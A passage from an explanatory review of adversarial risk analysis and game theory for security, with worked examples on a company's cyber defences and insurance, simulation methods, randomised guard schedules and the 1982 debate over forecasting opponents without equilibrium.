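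4. She puts that result into the diagram and moves back to the decision before it, until she reaches the defender's first choice.

Ross Shachter asked in 1986 for a way to solve influence diagrams with several decision-makers. According to *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025), González-Ortega, Rios Insua and Cano provided an ARA solution in 2019 for problems where every quantity has a limited list of values. The 2025 method also handles quantities that vary continuously, such as the share of a budget.

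### One company's controls and insurance

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* works through a case from inputs to recommendation. The case is a Spanish company with 60 staff, 90 computers worth €200,000, premises worth €5 million and a market share worth €1.5 million a year. It faces fires, viruses and one competitor, who may flood its website with traffic until customers can't use it and then win them over.

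The fires and viruses need only ordinary risk analysis. The estimated chance of a fire, based on fire brigade records from the city of Vitoria, is 0.022 a year. A fire that lasts two hours destroys everything. Without a firewall, each computer has a 0.33 chance of infection each month. An infection costs €31 to remove and about €14 in lost time.

The competitor can make up to 30 attempts, at €792 each. A successful attempt lasts four hours on average, and he gains the roughly €40,600 of business that the company loses. Each attempt has a 0.002 chance of being detected, and detection would cost him about €2.43 million. The company is unsure of his appetite for risk and of his beliefs about his capacity and how fast customers would leave. The simulation therefore draws these at random for each level, in gigabits per second (Gbps), of a service that absorbs hostile traffic. The last two columns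 follow from the published inputs and forecasts.

| Protection | Price | Chance that an attempt gets through | Average number of attempts forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 28 |
| 2 Gbps | €2,400 | 0.95 | 28 |
| 5 Gbps | €3,600 | 0.44 | 27 |
| 10 Gbps | €4,800 | 0.03 | 21 |
| 1,000 Gbps | €12,000 | 0.00 | 0 |

With three other controls and four insurance choices, the company has 160 combinations to compare. The best is an anti-fire system, a firewall, the 1,000 Gbps service and comprehensive insurance, with an expected utility of 0.9954 on a scale from 0 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0.8242. The inputs show what each of the cheaper items is worth:

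| Item | Price | Effect | Average saving in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-fire system | €1,500 | A fire destroys 21% of the property on average, instead of 49% | €33,000, or €6,600 with insurance |
| Firewall | €2,250 | 5 infections a year instead of 356 | €15,800, or €7,100 with insurance |
| Security procedures, on top of the firewall | €2,000 | 3 infections a year instead of 5 | €120 |
| Comprehensive insurance, on top of the other controls | About €500 | Pays 80% of fire damage and virus removal | €18,900 |

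The procedures are the only item that doesn't pay for itself. The 1,000 Gbps service costs €7,200 more than the 10 Gbps one, but with 10 Gbps the company would still expect to lose about €25,000 to the competitor. If it can spend only €8,000, it should buy the firewall, the 10 Gbps service and comprehensive insurance, which together cost €7,650.

The choice between the two best portfolios is much less secure. The only difference is that the comprehensive policy also covers virus removal. That cover is worth about €130 a year with the firewall in place and adds €100 to €200 to the premium. The published gap in expected utility, 0.0004, is equivalent to about €1,800. The preprint of *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* reports the same utilities, calculated from 1,000 draws. With that many draws, each portfolio's average cost would typically be off by about €1,100 through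 chance alone. The company should treat the two policies as tied.

The utility function also has the wrong shape. The paper calls the company risk-averse, but its formula makes the company indifferent between a certain loss of €2.66 million and an even chance of losing nothing or €7 million. That gamble loses €3.5 million on average, so the formula describes a risk-seeking company. The recommendation still holds, because every item in it is worth its price on average and a risk-averse company would value the protection more.

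### Why nested simulation is expensive

With 10 Gbps of protection, the published forecast spreads the competitor's choice over every number of attempts from 1 to 30 and gives no chance that he stays away. This can't be right, because if his capacity is at the weak end of the range the company considers possible, an attempt succeeds about 1% of the time and brings him about €400 on average, less than the €792 it costs him. The most likely explanation is that the program judged each of his options by a single simulated outcome, so that luck decided which one looked best, though the published text doesn't give enough detail to be sure. Simulation noise would then appear in the forecast as uncertainty about the competitor.

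The remedy is to average many outcomes for every option, and the cost of that grows quickly. Ekin and colleagues give the number of random draws as

|D| × [J × (|A| × Q + 2) + 2P],

where |D| is the number of protections, |A| the number of attacks and J the number of simulated attackers. Q is the number of outcomes behind each estimate of the attacker's expected utility, and P the number behind each estimate of the defender's. Take 40 protections, 31 attacks, 1,000 attackers, 1,000 outcomes for each of their options and 10,000 outcomes for the defender. The total is 40 × [1,000 × 31,002 + 20,000], or about 1.24 billion draws, and nearly all of them go into the attacker's problem. If each side gains a second decision with ten settings, the total rises a hundredfold.

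The analyst can avoid much of this computation when an attack can only succeed or fail. Each expected utility can then be calculated exactly, as in the two-site problem, which takes about 1.24 million short calculations instead.

### Augmented probability simulation

When there are too many options to list, or averages can't be computed exactly, *augmented probability simulation* avoids evaluating every protection. It moves randomly among the protections and spends more time at the better ones. The method requires all utilities to be positive.

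1. The program starts at any protection, draws an attack from the forecast for it, and draws an outcome.
2. It proposes another protection, usually a neighbouring one.
3. It draws one attacker, finds his best attack on the proposed protection by a similar random walk through his options, and draws an outcome.
4. It divides the defender's utility for the new outcome by her utility for the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, it moves to the new protection. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio.
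5. After many rounds it discards the early ones, and the protection it visited most often (the *mode*) is the answer.

In the long run, the program visits each combination of protection, attack and outcome in proportion to

u_D(d, a, s) × p_D(s|d, a) × p_D(a|d).

Adding this up over all attacks and outcomes gives ψ_D(d), the defender's expected utility for protection *d*, so the protection visited most often has the highest expected utility.

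In the two-site problem with a visible protection, suppose the defender's utility is 250 minus her loss. The program's current choice is to protect the waterworks, and the simulated attack failed, so the utility is 250. It then proposes protecting the monument and draws an attacker who destroys the waterworks, which gives a utility of 50, so it moves to the new choice with probability 50/250 = 0.2. Over a long run, the program spends time on each choice in proportion to its expected utility. The expected utilities are 202 for protecting the waterworks and 182.5 for protecting the monument, so it spends 53% of its time on the waterworks and 47% on the monument.

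That lead is narrow, and with hundreds of similar protections it would be hard to see which was ahead. Ekin and colleagues widen the lead by drawing *H* outcomes at each step and multiplying their utilities, which makes the visits proportional to ψ_D(d) raised to the power *H*. The waterworks then gets 73% of the visits at *H* = 10 and 99% at *H* = 50.

They timed both methods on a game in which each side chooses what share of its resources to commit, with the attacker's payoffs known. For an answer to the nearest 0.1, ordinary simulation took 0.007 seconds and the new method took 0.24. To the nearest 0.01, ordinary simulation took 13.5 seconds and the new method took 2.5. To the nearest 0.001, ordinary simulation gave no stable answer even with 10 million draws for the defender. The gain at 0.01 is useful but smaller than one would expect from counting steps, because *H* had to be 6,000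 for the defender's problem. For a short list of protections, ordinary simulation is simpler and faster.

Ekin and colleagues also solved a version of the company's problem in which the competitor was the only attacker and the company could buy from 0 to 195 Gbps of protection in steps of 5. Without protection, the forecast was that the competitor would certainly attack for 30 days. At 10 Gbps, the forecast was a mixture of long and short attacks, because small changes in the company's assumptions changed his best choice. At 15 Gbps, the forecast was that he would give up, so the recommendation was to buy that amount. The earlier advice to buy 1,000 Gbps came from a set of options with nothing between 10 and 1,000.

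Camacho and colleagues extend the technique to protections that the attacker can't see and to conflicts with several rounds. When he can't see the protection, the defender needs only one forecast of his actions instead of one for each protection, which saves a great deal of work. They assume that the attacker maximises his expected utility but treats the defender's choice as a chance event. Their example is a disinformation war in which each side can act repeatedly and at any intensity.

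*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (Wang and Neil, 2021) replaces random draws with a network of linked probability tables. When the defender observes an attack or its consequences, the software can revise the tables so she can adjust her next decision. Wang and Neil argue that ordinary simulation can't support this kind of updating.

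### Filters that opponents try to fool

The attacker has far more options when he can alter the data that a program classifies. A spammer can rewrite a message, so the filter has to account for what it said before he changed it. *Adversarial classification* (2018) uses ARA to forecast these changes. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and that 60% of genuine messages and 5% of unaltered spam contain the recipient's name. A filter that ignores possible changes gives a message with the name a 0.08 chance of being spam. If the forecast is that half of the spammers whose messages lack the name will add it, 52.5% of spam now contains the name, and the chance rises to 0.47. Realistic problems have too many possible alterations to list. Ekin and colleagues note that faster methods, which follow the slope of the utility function, need expected utilities that the analyst can write as a formula.

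### Finding what would change the answer

The easiest check, also used in the air-marshal case, is to find the forecast at which the best choice changes. In Ekin and colleagues' example of a hacker and ten levels of security, the company should prefer level 9 to level 8 if the chance of an attack at level 8 is above about 0.03. The company's forecast is about 0.4, so it could be more than ten times too high without changing that preference. The company can also test its belief about *e*, the hacker's liking for risk. Level 9 stays best unless the company is sure that *e* is below about 0.9.

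Ekin and colleagues had found that level 8, the full-knowledge answer, was fragile when they varied the hacker's payoffs and probabilities. They then tested the ARA answer, level 9, by making the company far less sure of the hacker's estimates, and it remained best. This second test was easier to pass because it only widened the company's beliefs about the hacker, whereas the first replaced the assumed hacker with a different one each time. The flip point is better evidence that level 9 is a sound choice.

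Ekin and colleagues recommend starting with the full-knowledge answer and keeping it if it is stable. If it isn't, the analyst moves to ARA and varies the distributions on the attacker's utilities and probabilities. If that answer isn't stable either, she gathers more information. If she can't, she chooses the option with the smallest maximum *regret*, which is how much worse she does than if she had known the truth.

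In the Spanish company's case, the anti-fire system stays in the best portfolio until the yearly chance of a fire falls from 0.022 to 0.0088. Based on the averages above, it should drop out at about 0.005. The difference is another sign that the simulation was too small to separate close options.

**Unknown depth of reasoning.** Laura McLay, Casey Rothschild and Seth Guikema combined level-k reasoning with *robust optimisation*, which looks for a choice that holds up across a set of possibilities without weighting them. In the two-site problem with a hidden protection, the defender's expected losses are:

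| | Level-0 or level-4 attacker | Level-2 attacker | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She protects the waterworks | 48 | 45 | 48 | 36 |
| She protects the monument | 12 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 |

She should protect the waterworks to minimize her worst loss, or the monument to minimize her regret. A robust method frees her from weighting the levels, but she still has to choose which of these to minimize.

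Sometimes the defender can say which results the attacker prefers, but not by how much. *Integrating Adversarial Risk Analysis in Cyber Resilience Assessment* (Rajala, 2026) describes a method for such cases, which Roponen, Rios Insua and Salo developed and applied to defence against drones. It uses *stochastic dominance*. One attack dominates another if, for every level of damage, it is at least as likely to cause that much or more, and for some level it is more likely. Any attacker who maximises expected utility and always wants more damage will prefer the dominant attack, whatever his attitude to risk. The defender can rule out the dominated attacks and compare her protections against the rest.

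Suppose all the defender knows in the two-site problem is that the attacker values the monument more than the waterworks. If she protects the waterworks, he will certainly attack the monument, and she expects to lose 48. If she protects the monument, he could attack either site, and she expects to lose 12 if he attacks the monument or 160 if he attacks the waterworks. Neither option is better in every case, so the method keeps both. To choose, she must also judge whether the chance that he would still attack a protected monument is above 0.757.

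### Two small firms

Rajala's master's thesis at Aalto University applied ARA to a water utility facing floods of traffic and a nursing home facing ransomware, where criminals lock or steal files and demand payment. For the water utility, the best choice was the 1,000 Gbps protection service without insurance. When Rajala cut the budget to €4,800, the best choice became comprehensive insurance without any protection.

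The nursing home had 36 possible portfolios. The best combined a second proof of identity at login, backups that nobody can alter, the lowest level of intrusion detection and insurance that pays 80% of a ransom. Its expected utility was 0.9969, compared with 0.9962 for the next best. Rajala then raised the assumed chance that an intruder gets past the login check from 0.10. The best portfolio changed permanently only at 0.28, but it switched back and forth at lower values because random differences between runs were as large as the gaps in expected utility between portfolios.

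Paying the ransom was the cheapest response in all 24 portfolios that included insurance. That follows almost directly from the inputs. The stolen data are worth €2 million to the home, the ransom is roughly €1 million and the insurer pays most of it, so the home loses about €0.2 million by paying. The model also assumes that the criminals return the files.

Rajala's test of the water utility's attitude to risk didn't include a cautious firm. The thesis uses the Spanish company's utility formula and varies a coefficient, which Rajala calls risk aversion, from 0.1 to 30. The best option under the reduced budget never changed, but a larger coefficient in that formula makes the firm fonder of risk. A cautious firm would value insurance more, so the advice probably holds.

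Finding reliable inputs was harder. Two industry reports gave average strengths of 2.69 and 23 Gbps for a traffic attack. A 5 Gbps service would stop an attack of the first size but not the second, so a firm's choice could depend on which report it read. The analyst also had to simplify the attackers. The ransomware criminals decide only whether to attack, although real ones make a series of choices after they get in. Rajala considered only attackers who maximise expected utility, because each additional decision rule would have needed its own judgements and a probability that the attacker follows it.

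Rajala concludes that small firms may lack the expertise to use ARA directly, and suggests applying it to networks of firms, where the results could guide regulators. Drawing the diagram can still help a firm see what an outsider could learn about its defences. Rajala thinks ordinary risk analysis is enough for basic measures such as the login check, since ARA recommended them too.

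## When ARA and game theory give the same answer

When the attacker sees the protection, a full-knowledge model is the special case of ARA in which the defender puts all probability on one description of the attacker. An analyst can therefore start from the full-knowledge answer and move on to ARA, as Ekin and colleagues recommend.

### When the attacker sees the protection

If the defender is certain of the attacker's utilities and probabilities, every draw from her distribution *F* produces the same attacker, with the same best attack b(d) against each protection *d*. Her forecast p_D(a|d) is 1 for that attack and 0 for every other, so her expected utility is ψ_D(d, b(d)), and she picks the protection that makes this largest. A game theorist would do the same arithmetic using *backward induction*, which means solving the last move first. In the two-site problem, this is the case where *v*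 is exactly 20.

Banks and colleagues show that ARA and game theory still give the same answer when the defender is unsure about the attacker. In Harsanyi's version of the problem, the attacker has a type τ with prior probability π(τ), and b(d, τ) is that type's best attack against *d*. The proof has four steps.

1. The Bayes-Nash defence is the *d* with the largest Σ_τ ψ_D(d, b(d, τ)) π(τ).
2. Group the types by the attack they would choose against *d*. Every type that chooses *a* contributes the same ψ_D(d, a), so the sum equals Σₐ ψ_D(d, a) × (total probability of the types that choose *a*).
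3. In ARA, p_D(a|d) is the probability of drawing an attacker whose best attack is *a*. If each possible draw is a type, and *F* serves as the prior, this is the quantity in brackets.
4. The sum is therefore Σₐ ψ_D(d, a) p_D(a|d), which is the ψ_D(d) that ARA maximises.

The five draws of *v* from the two-site problem (7, 31, 18, 26 and 12) illustrate the regrouping. If the defender protects the monument, she expects to lose 12, 160, 12, 160 and 12 against these five types, an average of 71.2. Grouping the types by the attack they choose gives the same average, 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 160.

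Harsanyi's version also assumes that the attacker knows the prior, but he doesn't use it here, because he has seen the protection and knows what he wants. The defender can therefore replace the common prior with her own beliefs and get the same defence. Banks and colleagues conclude that ARA gives analysts a formal way to specify the types and the prior required for such a game. This is a fair claim, because Harsanyi's theory doesn't specify where the prior comes from.

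ARA and game theory stop giving the same answer when the attacker has to predict something about the defender, as he does when she has private information or acts again after the attack. Rios and Rios Insua note that the game-theoretic solution of the defend-attack-defend problem requires each side to know the other's utilities and probabilities. Somali pirates who knew that the ship's owner would pay a ransom would attack an unguarded ship with probability about 0.7, compared with 0.19 in the ARA forecast.

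### When the attacker has to guess

In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, an attacker who can't see the protection must forecast it correctly, given the common prior, and the defender must forecast his actions correctly too. ARA requires only that the defender choose the best reply to her own forecast, so she can think the attacker is wrong about her.

Equilibrium also requires the attacker to know more. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an attacker who can't see the defence needs to know the defender's payoffs as well as his own, an assumption they think is much harder to justify in practice.

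A port with two gates shows how the advice can differ. It has one guard, whom an intruder can't see from outside. An intrusion succeeds with probability 0.2 at the guarded gate and 0.8 at the other, and a successful one costs the port 100. At nine ports in ten, the guard has to stay at the main gate, because moving him would cost 70 and could save at most 60. This port can move him for nothing. Its expected losses are:

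| | Intruder uses the side gate | Intruder uses the main gate |
|---|---|---|
| Guard moves to the side gate | 20 | 80 |
| Guard stays at the main gate | 80 | 20 |

The intruder gains the same from either gate, so he uses the one he thinks is less likely to have the guard. If the figure of one port in ten is common knowledge, he believes the guard is at the main gate with probability at least 0.9, so he goes to the side gate. The port's best reply is to move the guard, which leaves it with an expected loss of 20, and this is the only equilibrium.

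Now suppose the port's manager learns that a contractor has been talking about her flexible guard. She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the intruder has heard. If he has, she expects him to be 80% sure that this port can move its guard and to assume that any port that can will do so. He would then use the main gate. She therefore puts the probability that he uses the main gate at 0.7, and expects to lose 38 if the guard stays and 62 if the guard moves. Under ARA, she should leave the guard where he is.

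A game theorist could reply that the model should include the gossip by treating intruders who have heard it and intruders who have not as two types. In the equilibrium of that larger game, the port moves its guard with probability 5/8, an intruder who has heard the gossip is indifferent between the gates, and the port expects to lose 50. The disagreement is now about how far the intruder reasons. If he stops where the manager thinks he does, she loses 38. If he goes one step further and expects the guard to stay, he uses the side gate and she loses 80.

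Beliefs can also conflict when there are more than two parties. Banks and colleagues find that in an auction with two bidders, the mirror equilibrium leads to the same bid as the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. With three bidders the answers can differ, because two of them may privately hold different opinions about what the third will pay, and no single common prior can contain both opinions. A defender facing two rival gangs is in the same position if each gang judges the other differently from the way she does.

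Sometimes both sides know all the payoffs and finding the equilibria still doesn't settle what the defender should do. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe a state that has threatened to retaliate if an adversary attacks. The state decides whether it means the threat, and the adversary decides whether to attack. If he attacks and the threat is real, both lose 1,000. If he attacks and it is a bluff, the state loses 1 and he gains 1. If he does not attack, a real threat gains the state 1 and costs him 1, and a bluff leaves both at zero. The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises: a real threat with no attack, and a bluff with an attack. With ARA, the state chooses between them by forecasting whether the adversary will attack. It should mean the threat only if it puts the probability of an attack below one in a thousand.

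Repeated interaction can bring players' beliefs closer together. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, say that common knowledge of the type distribution "rarely holds in practical applications". Their players start with different priors and revise them after every round, and with more rounds the equilibria approach the equilibrium for the true distribution. But their model assumes that every player's type becomes public after each round and that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs throughout, and few attackers would reveal that much.

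### Dominated defences and impossible attacks

One defence *dominates* another if it is at least as good against every attack and better against at least one. Game theorists expect a rational player to avoid dominated choices. Banks and colleagues, who credit a 2020 paper by Esteban and others, state that the defence ARA recommends is also not dominated if the protection is hidden and the defender gives every attack a positive probability.

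To prove this, suppose some defence *d′* dominated the recommended one, *d*. Then ψ_D(d′, a) would be at least as large as ψ_D(d, a) for every attack *a*, and larger for at least one. Multiplying these utilities by the attacks' positive probabilities and adding up would give *d′* a higher expected utility than *d*, which is impossible because *d* has the highest.

The condition matters in the two-site problem. With no protection, the defender loses 160 on average if the attacker chooses the waterworks and 48 if he chooses the monument. If she protects the waterworks, she loses 40 and 48, so protecting it dominates doing nothing. But if she gives an attack on the waterworks a probability of exactly zero, the two options tie at 48 and a computer may return either one. Even a probability of one in a million would make protecting the waterworks the better option.

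The result rightly doesn't extend to protections that the attacker sees. Bier's neglected harbour is worse for the city than the well-protected one against either attack, so neglecting it is a dominated choice. Neglect can still be the better choice, because it changes which attack the attacker chooses.

Another result from the same source lets the defender rule out some attacks. Suppose that, for every protection, the highest utility she thinks attack *a* could give the attacker is below the lowest she thinks attack *a′* could give him. He then prefers *a′* whatever protection he expects her to have chosen, so *a* has probability zero. Banks and colleagues print the condition with "sup" on both sides, where it has to stand for the range of values she thinks possible. A reader who takes it to mean the upper limit of each range will rule out too many attacks. If his utility is uniform between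 0 and 10 for *a* and, independently, between 0 and 20 for *a′*, the upper limit is lower for *a*, but *a* is still the better attack a quarter of the time.

In the two-site problem with a hidden protection, this can spare the defender her hardest estimate, which is *r*, the attacker's probability that the monument is the protected site. Suppose she is sure that *v* is below 25. If she protects the monument, attacking it is worth 20 to him and attacking the waterworks is worth less than 20. If she protects the waterworks, attacking the monument is worth 80 to him and attacking the waterworks is worth less than 5. He attacks the monument in either case, so she protects it and expects to lose 12. Game theory gives the same answer.

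Banks and colleagues suggest repeating such eliminations, removing the defender's dominated options, then the attacker's, and so on until neither has any left to remove. The later rounds need a stronger assumption than the first. To rule out an attack because it makes sense only against a defence she would never choose, the defender has to believe that the attacker knows enough about her losses to rule out that defence too.

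### Protecting a site at random

So far, the defender of the two sites has either protected one site or divided a budget between them. She could also choose a site at random each morning. If the attacker can't see which site she protects and her attack forecast is fixed, randomizing can't reduce her expected loss below that of the best fixed choice, because it only averages the losses from the fixed choices. Randomizing can help if the attacker learns the odds, because her forecast then depends on them.

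Game theorists study this in *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits herself first and a follower replies after seeing the commitment. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, give a small example. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

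If both choose at once, *a* is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so he plays *c* and she gets 2. If she commits to *b*, he plays *d* and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between *a* and *b*, he expects 1 from *d* and 0.5 from *c*, so he plays *d* and she gets 3.5 on average. She can do slightly better by playing *a* more often, because he prefers *d* as long as she plays *a* less than two-thirds of the time. Her average payoff approaches 3.67 as she nears that limit.

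The follower must know the odds but not the result of the draw. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that if the follower sees the result before acting, the leader gets only an average of what her fixed choices would give her, which can't beat the best of them. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about monitors that a defender switches between the links of a computer network.

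Suppose the two-site defender guards the monument with probability *x* each day and the waterworks otherwise, and the attacker knows *x*. An attack on the monument succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6*x*, and one on the waterworks with probability 0.2 + 0.6*x*. He prefers the monument if

100(0.8 − 0.6*x*) is greater than *v*(0.2 + 0.6*x*).

The attacker most drawn to the waterworks has *v* = 40. He prefers the monument as long as *x* is below 72/84, which is the 6/7 given earlier for a defender who can make a believable promise. At that value she guards the waterworks one day in seven, an attack on the monument succeeds with probability 0.286, and her expected loss is 60 × 0.286 = 17.1, compared with 48 for the best fixed choice. Guarding the monument more often raises her expected loss, to 31.7 at nine days in ten, because attackers with high valuations start switching to the waterworks.

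The same protection was worth nothing to her as a fixed choice. The schedule's expected loss of 17.1 is close to the 15.2 she gets by dividing the money 83–17, and a schedule also works for a guard or a patrol boat that she can't divide. It also makes intelligence less valuable. Knowing *v* exactly would have cut her expected loss by 22.5 when she had to fix the protection at one site, but with a schedule that she can adjust to *v*, it would cut the loss only from 17.1 to 13.0.

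A worst-case planner can randomise too. She chooses the odds so that her expected loss is the same whichever site he attacks, and his aims then don't matter. Setting 200(0.2 + 0.6*x*) equal to 60(0.8 − 0.6*x*) gives *x* = 0.05, so she guards the waterworks 19 days in 20 and expects to lose about 46.2, the same as in the mirror equilibrium. The losses match because, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the lowest expected loss to which she can limit herself against any attacker equals the highest that a wholly hostile attacker can force on her.

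### Security games with uncertain attackers

Computer scientists have built such schedules for airports and flights since the 2000s. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the defender doesn't know which type of attacker she faces. Paruchuri and colleagues give each type a probability and its own payoffs, let every type make its best reply to the schedule, and look for the schedule that gives the defender the best average result. This is the ARA calculation with a schedule in place of a fixed protection, and the equivalence proof applies unchanged.

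With one known attacker, the best schedule is easy to find. For each possible attack, the analyst finds the defender's best schedule among those that make that attack the attacker's best reply, then compares these schedules. If *v* is 40, the defender's loss is 17.1 under the best schedule that leads the attacker to choose the monument and 142.9 under the best one that leads him to choose the waterworks, so she picks the first.

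Having several types of attacker makes this much harder, because each type may reply differently. With 5 attacks and 10 types, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations of replies. Paruchuri and colleagues avoided listing them by writing a single optimisation that chooses the schedule and every type's reply together. Los Angeles airport tested a system built on this method, and *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe, 2011) reports more than three years of use there. US air marshals used a version with only one type of attacker for some international flights, which makes it a full-knowledge model.

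Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2011), in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, replaced the short list of types with continuous distributions over the attacker's payoffs. For each schedule, they computed the probability that each target is the attacker's best choice. One version did this by drawing attackers at random and counting how often each target was best. This probability is the same as ARA's attack forecast. They also found that a model with only a few types generally gives poor schedules.

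In the two-site example, this can happen if the defender replaces the range from 0 to 40 with two equally likely types, *v* = 10 and *v* = 30. The best schedule then guards the monument about 95% of the time, just enough to keep the *v* = 30 type there, and she predicts a loss of 13.8. But under her original range, a quarter of attackers have *v* above 30 and switch to the waterworks, so her true expected loss is 48.8, slightly worse than guarding the waterworks every day.

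Learning from past attacks is a poor substitute for eliciting the attacker's aims. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives a method for learning how common each attacker type is, but assumes that the defender already knows every type's payoffs. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and proves that, in the worst case, a defender who sees only which attack came can keep losing for a number of rounds of the order of 2⁶⁴, if computers store the payoffs as ordinary 32-bit numbers. If she also learns the attacker's type after each round, her average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The worst case is artificial, built so that nearly every schedule teaches her nothing, but a real defender still sees far fewer attacks than any of these methods need.

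According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), people usually assume that the attacker knows the odds because he can watch for a long time while the defender builds a reputation for keeping to them. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that he always watches, since surveillance is costly and some defences are hard to see. They prove that in a broad class of games this doesn't matter, because the schedule a defender would commit to is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who can't watch. Their proof assumes that she knows his payoffs and that he attacks one target. If she knew that *v* was 40, she would guard the monument with probability 6/7 either way. If *v* could be anywhere from 0 to 40, she would guard it with probability 6/7 under the best schedule to commit to and 16/17 in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

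In that case she should publish the odds. If the attacker hasn't learned the schedule and assumes she always guards the monument, he attacks the waterworks whenever *v* is above 25, and she expects to lose 64.3.

**Keeping to the draw.** On a day when the draw tells the defender to guard the waterworks, she knows that the attacker prefers the monument and that she is leaving it open. Her expected loss that day is 48, and it would be 12 if she overruled the draw. But if she always overrules it, he will eventually notice, and her expected loss will rise to 67.5. The draw must also stay secret. If he learned the result each morning, she would lose 64.7 on average, which is worse than guarding the waterworks permanently. She should prefer the schedule unless she thinks the chance of such a leak is above about 0.65. Yin and Tambe developed a method that allows for errors in how the defender carries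 out a schedule and how the attacker observes it.

*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that for almost all payoffs, the defender's best commitment is either a fixed choice or a random one to which the attacker has at least two equally good replies, one worse for her than another. For example, if she knew that *v* was 40, guarding the monument six days in seven would leave him indifferent, and she would lose 142.9 if he chose the waterworks. Spreading her belief about *v* over a range reduces this risk, because only an attacker at the top of the range is then indifferent.

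The top of the range is a guess, though. If *v* can reach 45, her expected loss is 31.1. She can leave a margin for error by guarding the waterworks one day in five. That keeps every attacker with *v* up to 47 at the monument, and it raises her expected loss only from 17.1 to 19.2.

Random schedules therefore belong on ARA's list of protections whenever the defender can publish the odds and keep the draw secret. Listing only the two fixed choices increases the two-site defender's loss by about 31, more than learning *v* exactly could reduce it.

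The table compares the methods. The last column shows the defender's expected loss in the two-site problem, calculated using her belief that *v* could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

| Method | What she must supply | What it guarantees | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, visible protection | His exact utilities and probabilities | The best defence, if those are exact | 67.5 |
| ARA, visible protection | A distribution over his utilities and probabilities | The lowest expected loss on her beliefs, as in the Bayes-Nash solution | 48 |
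| ARA, hidden protection | The same, and a distribution for his forecast of her choice | The lowest expected loss on her beliefs, and no dominated defence if every attack is possible | 16.1 if she knows nothing about *r* |
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium, hidden protection | Both sides' payoffs for every type, and a prior that both sides know | Neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone | 46.2 |
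| ARA with a public random schedule, or a Bayesian Stackelberg game | A distribution over his utilities and probabilities, and a schedule that he will learn | At least as good, on her beliefs, as any fixed visible protection | 17.1 |
| Worst-case random schedule | Her own losses and the chances of success | A limit on her expected loss whatever he wants, if the draw stays secret | 46.2 |

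## Whether a defender should forecast an opponent without assuming equilibrium

In the two-site problem with a hidden protection, the defender expects to lose 16.1 if she uses ARA and knows nothing about *r*, and 46.2 in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. She expects to lose less under ARA because she protects the monument and thinks the attacker probably underestimates how likely she is to do so, a mistake he doesn't make in equilibrium. Decision analysts and game theorists have argued since 1982 about whether a player may count on her opponent being wrong about her.

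### The exchange of 1982

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Kadane and Larkey proposed that a player should forecast the other players' moves as she would the weather. She would base her probabilities on fields such as cognitive psychology and not assume equilibrium. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* explains that, in their view, what the other players want, whether they are rational, and whether they think she is rational are all empirical questions, so rational players may not reach an equilibrium.

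Harsanyi replied in a comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* in the same issue of *Management Science*. He argued that rejecting game theory's solutions meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He also complained, in a passage quoted in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities* (Liu and Xiong, 2017), that a player who isn't told how to choose his probabilities is only being told to do whatever he thinks best. He accepted that real players may not be fully rational, but thought game theory could still help others form reasonable expectations about them.

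Kadane and Larkey developed their answer a year later in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*. They argued that researchers often confuse how people should play with how they do play. On this view, an equilibrium may describe what two ideal players ought to do and still be a poor forecast of one particular opponent. That is a good answer to the charge of throwing information away, but it doesn't give the player a method for finding her probabilities.

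Camacho and colleagues describe ARA as a working form of Kadane and Larkey's approach. Each simulated attacker solves his own problem as well as he can, so the defender does use his rationality, but she doesn't assume that he shares her beliefs. This fully answers Harsanyi's objection when the attacker can see the protection, because he doesn't need to forecast her choice. When he can't see it, the question is how much she can infer from his rationality.

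### What rationality reveals without shared beliefs

Liu and Xiong answer Harsanyi with *rationalizability*, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each published in 1984. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the opponent. That belief may give weight only to actions that are themselves best replies to some belief of his, and so on without end. To find these actions in a two-player game, an analyst deletes every action that does worse than some alternative no matter what the opponent does, and repeats this for both players until no more actions can be deleted.

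If both sides know the defender's losses and know that *v*, the waterworks' value to the attacker, is below 25, the deletions leave only an attack on the monument, so the attacker's rationality is enough to predict his target.

If they know instead that *v* is 30, his rationality doesn't help her forecast his attack. He prefers the waterworks if he expects her to protect the monument (24 against 20) and the monument if he expects her to protect the waterworks (80 against 6). She wants to protect whichever site he attacks. Each player's two choices are both best replies to some belief, so she could put the probability of an attack on the waterworks anywhere from 0 to 1. Deriving the equilibrium forecast of 3/13 requires an assumption about their beliefs as well as their rationality.

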